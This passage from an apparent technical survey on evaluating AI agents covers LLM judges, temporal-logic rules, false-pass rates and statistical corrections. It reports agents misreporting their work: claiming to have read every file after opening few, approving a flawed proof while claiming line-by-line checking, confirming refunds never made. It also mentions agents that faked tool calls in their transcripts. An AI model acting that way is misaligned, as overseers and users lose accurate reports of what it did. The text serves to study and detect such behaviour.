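In Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, the rules concern how an agent must work, and the notation is based on linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A rule for the refund run could be

¬confirm W update,

where ¬ means "not" and W means that the left side holds until the right side happens, if it ever does. In words, the agent must not confirm a change before it has updated the booking, and if it never updates the booking, it must never confirm.

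The refund run breaks this rule at line 12. If the software handled messages like tool calls and could recognise a confirmation, it could stop the message before the customer saw it. It couldn't do this with a rule that something must happen eventually, because the agent might still comply until the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez also wrote a rule to test whether an agent's answer came from what it had read:

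∀e ∈ ent(a), e ∈ out(τ).

One rule is that every file path, function name or other identifier in an agent's answer must appear in a file that the agent opened. Researchers tested this rule by asking three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects, and collected 1,917 traces. Half of the runs used a prompt that instructed the agent to refuse to answer unless it had read the answer in a file.

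They then asked a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whether the trace supported every factual claim in the answer. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but since both rejected most answers, about 75% agreement would be expected by chance, which is why kappa was only 0.09. These figures imply the following split:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
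|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted | 2.5% | 18.5% |
| Rule rejected | 4% | 75% |

In the table, the rule rejected about three in five of the answers that the judge accepted. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. One likely reason is that the rule counts only opened files, whereas the judge could accept any tool result. An agent that saw the right path in a directory listing without opening the file would break the rule, but the judge might still accept its answer.

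The rule checks that the identifiers in an answer appear in the log, but not that the log supports the answer. This explains the answers that only the rule accepted. A refusal contains no identifiers, so it passes automatically. An agent can also open a file, wrongly say that the function is defined there, and pass because the file's path appears in the log.

### Why this judge was strict

Most of the judges in earlier sections passed too many failed runs, while this one rejected nearly everything. Part of the reason is probably that it had to confirm every claim, so one unsupported detail was enough for it to reject an answer. A judge that only decides whether a run succeeded can overlook a doubtful detail. Some of these answers were long. One contained 76 paths and identifiers, of which 53 appeared in files the agent had opened.

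This strictness would be a drawback if a developer used the judge to decide whether the agent had found the right file. With the ordinary prompt, the two larger models gave the correct location about half the time, yet the published agreement rates imply that the judge rejected at least 95% of their answers. Most of the correct answers would therefore have been wrongly marked as failures.

Other explanations are possible. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the judge used its own knowledge of well-known software projects to spot wrong locations. The judge's prompt also calls the log a "trace summary", so the judge may have received shortened results and rejected claims that the full results would have supported.

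A researcher would have to ask the same judge both questions about the same traces to isolate the effect of the question. Mohammadi's results make an effect plausible, since his small judge caught improper steps when told to check each step but missed most of the invented claims in the replies. Nobody has checked by hand whether Elkoussy and Perez's answers are supported, so it is also unclear whether the rule or the judge was right more often.

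### Comparing what an agent read with what it claimed

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They gave agents five review tasks, such as checking 240 mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Software identified which files each agent had read, and a judge compared this with the agent's claims.

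Smyth and colleagues used software to find every line that occurred in only one file. A file counted as read if at least one of its unique lines appeared in a tool result. Its name in a directory listing didn't count. This standard is generous because an agent that saw one unique line of a long file got credit for the whole file.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final message and report and lists of the files the agent had and hadn't read, but not the trace. For each incomplete review, it decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or left it unmentioned. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full.

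The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They claimed to have read everything in 53% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the unread files in 28%, and admitted to them in 20%. The last three columns below are percentages of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs with every file read (%) | Admitted the gap (%) | Left it unmentioned (%) | Claimed a complete review (%) |
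|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 33 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 15 | 22 | 63 |
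| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 18 | 9 | 74 |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini, which refused three of the tasks and had 40. Grok rarely claimed a complete review, but in two thirds of its incomplete reviews it didn't mention the gap. A customer who read only the last column would therefore think Grok disclosed gaps much more often than it did.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files (58%) than agents that had read every file (32%). Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (77%), but they had warned the user.

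These rates shouldn't be taken as typical of agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and scattered the evidence because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler ones, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus.

The judge's task was much easier than that of an ordinary transcript judge, which would have had to detect 239 unopened proofs itself. Smyth and colleagues had it grade each incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91% of the reviews. But they don't report a comparison with human labels, and Im's results show that a judge can be consistently wrong. Most of the inconsistent verdicts were between claiming a complete review and not mentioning the gap, so the total for these two columns is more reliable than either alone.

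### What a trustworthy log requires

All of these methods depend on how complete the log is. The conference developer could find the invented speakers because the software saved the inputs and outputs of each step. If it had saved only tool names, the call to `getTracks` would have looked like good evidence.

Agents can also pass work to other agents (subagents), whose actions the software may store separately. In one run, Claude Fable 5 used seven subagents to read 519 files and truthfully reported full coverage. Smyth and colleagues could confirm this only because they had added the subagents' records to the trace. If they had left those records out, the claim would have looked false.

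Some evidence reaches the agent without a tool call. Flynt points out that if a developer puts a document directly into the agent's prompt, the log contains no retrieval event for it. A check that ignores the prompt would reject an answer based on that document.

The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 faked tool calls in their transcripts. A checking program should therefore use records that the surrounding software writes and stores out of the agent's reach. A program that searches a plain text transcript might count something the agent typed as a tool result.

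Even a protected log can contain entries that are only claims, such as the status field in AppWorld or a MedAgentBench tool's report of a write it didn't make. For important claims, such as a refund, the program should check the final record as well as the logged call.

### Rules that don't match the task

A program applies its rules exactly, even when they are wrong. One of Flynt's questions asks whether an employee in human resources could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The expected answer is no, because her role doesn't let her open meeting transcripts. The agent found that she had attended at least one meeting with both colleagues, and answered yes. It isn't clear that she attended the discussion in question, but the expected answer would be no even if she had, because the rule considers only what her role lets her open and ignores what people learn by attending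 meetings.

(The agent opened transcripts that the employee wasn't allowed to see, and Flynt counts seven violations. Yet the published overall score of 0.230 is exactly 0.6 × 0.384, the weight times the trajectory score, so it seems to leave out the penalty for them.)

Flynt's overall results are another reason to check the rules. The agent's answer score was lower with access to the records than without it on questions about causes (0.063 with access, 0.220 without) and questions about absence (0.359 with access, 0.487 without). The agent may have searched badly, but some of the expected answers may also have been wrong or too narrow.

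Flynt's software drafts its rules by observing an agent's first run, and a reviewer then corrects the draft. If the agent never checks the refund policy during that run, the draft won't include a rule requiring the check, and the reviewer has to notice the omission.

Enforcing strict rules about order can also reduce accuracy. Elkoussy and Perez gave seven models arithmetic tasks with a prescribed sequence of tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of the answers right but followed the full sequence in only 15% of runs. When the software blocked calls that broke a rule, the model's accuracy fell to 71%. Blocking improved rule-following in five of the seven models, but it also reduced accuracy in five. The drop doesn't prove that the blocked calls were harmless, because the interruptions may have confused the models. But it suggests that a developer should test how a rule affects results before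 enforcing it.

A rule can also be too loose. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract single facts from a trace and a logic solver to combine them. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel stay that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver finds that the cost is acceptable but the dates are not, so the run fails.

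The verdict is right, but the formal rule requires only that check-in is no earlier than arrival. A hotel booking from 18 March would pass even though it would leave the user without a room for two nights. The solver's proof is valid for this rule, but a person has to check that the rule matches the request.

Zhou and colleagues report that their method was on average 16.6% more accurate than language-model judges. But the reference labels were majority votes of three language models, one of which, Claude 4.5 Opus, was also the judge in the main comparison. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with those models, and the advantage may not hold when the method is scored against correct outcomes.

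### Claims that no event settles

An accurate statement can still mislead, and a program that checks only whether each claim is true would miss this. In one of Smyth and colleagues' release checks, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The log supports this, because the agent had run the files through a compiler. But it had never read 85 of them, and a manager deciding whether to release the software would probably assume it had read them all. The judge classed this as leaving the gap unmentioned.

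Claims about the quality of an agent's thinking are even harder to check. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs the model approved it and reported that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. When the model restated the proof, it replaced that step with the correct version without mentioning the change. The log can show that the model was given the whole proof, but no event in it shows whether the model checked the proof.

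## Measuring a judge's false-pass rate and correcting for it

When no program can determine whether a run succeeded, a developer may have to rely on a judge, and needs to know how often the judge passes failed runs. Overall agreement with the true outcomes doesn't show this. If 80% of runs succeed, a judge that passes every run agrees with the true outcome 80% of the time, but its false-pass rate is 100%.

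That judge's balanced accuracy is only 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 combinations of judging method and model, and found that judges with higher balanced accuracy estimated agents' success rates more accurately. But a judge with a 40% false-pass rate and no false fails has the same balanced accuracy as one with the reverse, so a developer needs both error rates.

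### How to validate a judge

1. Label a set of runs using a source that doesn't depend on the agent's narration, such as the final database.
2. Include enough false successes.
3. Use different tasks for tuning the judge's instructions and for testing the judge.
4. Estimate the false-pass and false-fail rates separately for each agent.
5. Add pairs of traces with the same events but different narration.
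6. Repeat the validation when the agent or the judge changes.

A person who labels runs should check the environment state before reading the agent's account, so that the account doesn't sway them. Finding enough failures can take a lot of labelling. If 20% of runs fail, a developer has to label about 500 runs to find 100 failures.

A judge's false-pass rate can depend heavily on the mix of failures it grades. Suppose a judge passes 60% of false successes and 5% of all other failures. In Advani's data, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The same judge would therefore have a false-pass rate of about 12% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Qwen. A developer who adds false successes to the set should measure the two kinds of failure separately, then weight each rate by how common that kind is among the agent's real failures. Otherwise the overall rate will be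 too high.

The paired traces test whether the false-pass rate would change if the agent changed only its style. For the airline refund run, one version would keep the confident closing message and the other would admit that the booking hasn't changed. The developer should also run the judge twice on identical traces as a control.

When only the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the old labelled traces. LangChain and Microsoft recommend this, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). A new agent needs new labels, because the old traces don't contain its mistakes. Li points out that re-scoring a fixed set of outputs can show that the judge is stable, but not that it is accurate on the work of a new version of the agent.

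### Tuning a rubric on labelled runs

A developer with labelled runs could also use them to improve the judge. Quinn and colleagues do this with RubricForge, which starts from a generic rubric and has the judge grade some training traces. A language model then reads the traces the judge misgraded, with their true labels, and rewrites the rubric. After about 200 gradings, RubricForge keeps the rubric whose grades best matched the labels on a separate validation set.

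Quinn and colleagues tested this on τ-bench with a small Qwen2.5 model as both agent and judge. The judge got 20 of 26 validation traces right with the chosen rubric and 17 with the generic one, a gain of 11.5 percentage points. On 62 test traces from other tasks, it got 48 right with the chosen rubric and 45 with the generic one, a gain of less than 5 points. The validation result probably overstated the improvement because RubricForge had used those traces to choose the rubric.

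Of the 62 test runs, 52 had failed. The generic rubric passed 9 of these and the new one passed 6, so the false-pass rate fell by a third, from 0.173 to 0.115. Quinn and colleagues overstate this reduction when they describe it as roughly half as many false passes.

The same three traces account for the whole gain in agreement and the whole drop in the false-pass rate. Quinn and colleagues report that the gain in agreement isn't significant (p = 0.248) and argue that the benefit lies in the lower false-pass rate, but the evidence for that benefit is no stronger.

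The new rubric may simply have made the judge stricter. The generic rubric passed 11 runs, of which only 2 had succeeded. If the judge had failed three of those 11 at random, all three would have been false passes about half the time. RubricForge also selects for overall agreement, which favours strictness when most runs fail. On the test set, a judge that failed every run would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the new rubric.

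In one of the three traces, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The criterion that the paper lists as catching this is about authenticating the customer, which has no obvious connection to a payment error. Both rubrics also failed 8 of the 10 successful runs, so a developer couldn't rely on a judge that used either one.

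### Solving for the true success rate

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, they can correct the pass rate without improving the judge. The earlier formula for the observed pass rate was q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves q − FPR = p × (TPR − FPR), so the true success rate is

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

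The confident narrator, the invented agent from earlier, had a pass rate of 0.60. The judge passed 90% of its successes and 40% of its failures, so the formula gives (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.40, which is the agent's true success rate.

The correction fails if the judge passes successful and failed runs equally often, because the denominator is then zero. It is also unreliable when the two rates are close. In Im's study, GPT-4.1-mini passed about 98% of successful runs and 89% of failed ones. With a difference of 9 percentage points, an error of one point in the observed pass rate would change the corrected rate by about 11 points.

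### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are estimates too. If the judge passed 40 of 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate is about 0.30 to 0.50. Even if the developer knew q and TPR exactly, that uncertainty alone would give a range of about 0.26 to 0.50 for the confident narrator's success rate.

Lee and colleagues combine this error with the error in the other two rates. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

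[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of runs the judge graded, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. With 1,000 graded runs and 100 labels of each kind, the interval for the confident narrator is about 0.26 to 0.54. Having the judge grade a million runs would narrow it only to about 0.28 to 0.52, since most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled failures.

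With small labelled sets, how the interval is calculated also matters. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* warns that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled group. In simulations with a false-pass rate of 0.3, their 95% intervals contained the true success rate about 95% of the time.

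A developer with 200 labels might do better without the judge. If they label 200 randomly chosen runs and 80 have succeeded, the estimate is again 0.40, but the interval is about 0.33 to 0.47, half as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues found that if a judge has the same error rate on successes and failures, that rate must be below about 15% for the correction to be more precise than using the labels directly, even with unlimited graded runs and the most favourable success rate. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

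### Error rates borrowed from another agent

To collect fewer labels, a developer might measure the judge's error rates on one agent and reuse them for others. If they applied the plain narrator's false-pass rate of 0.15 to the confident narrator, the formula would give (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.60. The correction would seem to confirm the raw pass rate, although the true success rate is 0.40.

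Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error for large samples:

bias = [p × (TPR − TPR′) + (1 − p) × (FPR − FPR′)] / (TPR′ − FPR′),

where TPR′ and FPR′ are the borrowed rates. Here the bias is 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Real agents differ by at least this much. Li had three judges grade patches from 35 coding agents on the same 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. GPT-6 Sol's false-pass rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 7.5% to 95%. The judges saw only the issue and the patch, so the agents' narration can't explain the differences.

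On the same tasks, the judges' false-pass rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes. The tests may also have wrongly rejected some of their correct patches, and Li is still waiting for an independent human review of the patches.

This pattern can make an upgrade look better than it is. One change to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol judged the change to be an improvement of 8.0 and 9.6 points, respectively.

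Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points across 20 pairs of versions. The judges understated real differences between versions but were also more lenient with the newer ones. These two errors partly cancelled out in the uncorrected scores, but the correction removed the understatement and magnified the effect of the leniency.

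Correcting a judge's verdicts with borrowed error rates can rank two models in the wrong order. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends checking TPR − FPR for each model before sharing error rates between models. For Mistral Large, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and a developer who saw that difference would have known not to share the rates. But this check requires labels for every model, so it brings back much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

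Another option is to correct for the features that make traces hard to judge, such as length. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges passed 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third of traces, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A developer could estimate error rates separately by length, type of task and number of tool calls. But when Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 groups, 600 labels were enough to cover only 21% of the runs, and 4,800 labels covered about 80%.

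### Auditing a random sample

A safer approach is to label a random sample of the agent's own runs and use the judge only to refine the result. Fiedler favours a method of this kind called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

p = success rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all runs − judge's pass rate in the sample).

Suppose 42% of 200 sampled runs succeeded, and the judge passed 62% of the sample but 60% of all runs. The sample probably had a slightly higher success rate than the full set of runs, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the confident narrator, λ would be about 0.5, so the estimate would be 0.42 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.41.

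A poor judge can't distort this estimate much, because the random sample shows its errors on this agent. But a poor judge doesn't save much labelling either. With the confident narrator's judge, 200 labels would give an estimate at most as precise as about 267 labels would without a judge. In Li's comparison of two versions of a coding agent on 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%.

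Ameur and colleagues compared random audits with borrowed error rates on partly simulated data for four agents. With borrowed rates, the bias reached 24.5 points, and the ranking of the four agents was never fully correct in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

The developer should decide the size of the audit beforehand or use a method that allows early stopping. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations, so a developer who stops as soon as the result looks decisive could easily stop at a wrong result. An interval designed for repeated checking was wider, but it contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of simulations.

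### What to disclose

Evaluation bodies have started to publish guidance on automatic grading. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on the draft practices for testing language models that it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluation bodies, covers how to design, run and debug automated evaluations, and notes that a language model often does the grading.

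A joint paper by NIST, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and other evaluators gives more specific advice on traces. According to NIST, it describes a process in which developers build tools for reviewing traces by repeatedly testing and revising them. UK AISI's documentation for one such tool, Inspect Scout, covers measuring its accuracy against traces labelled by people. Examples from Meridian Labs, which helped build Inspect Scout, show that labels can distinguish several problems in the same trace, so a developer could label a false claim and a policy violation separately.

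For the confident narrator, an evaluation report might disclose the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the judge saw | The whole trace, including the closing message, with tool results cut to 800 characters |
| Raw pass rate | 60% of 1,000 runs |
| False-pass rate | 40 of 100 labelled failures (95% interval 0.30 to 0.50) |
| False-fail rate | 10 of 100 labelled successes (0.04 to 0.16) |
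| Source of the labels | The final database after this agent's own runs |
| Corrected success rate | 0.40 (0.26 to 0.54) |
| Disagreements | All 50 traces on which the judge and the outcome check differed |

Evaluators should describe the judge's input specifically, because error rates measured on full traces may not apply to shortened ones. In his checklist, Fiedler also asks them to say whether they shared error rates between models and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. If the error rates are poor or differ widely between models, he recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

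Other people can review the disagreements to see whether the judge or the outcome check was wrong. If half of the 40 apparent false passes turned out to be valid work that the check had rejected, the judge's false-pass rate would fall from 40% to 25%, and the agent's corrected success rate would rise from 0.40 to about 0.52.
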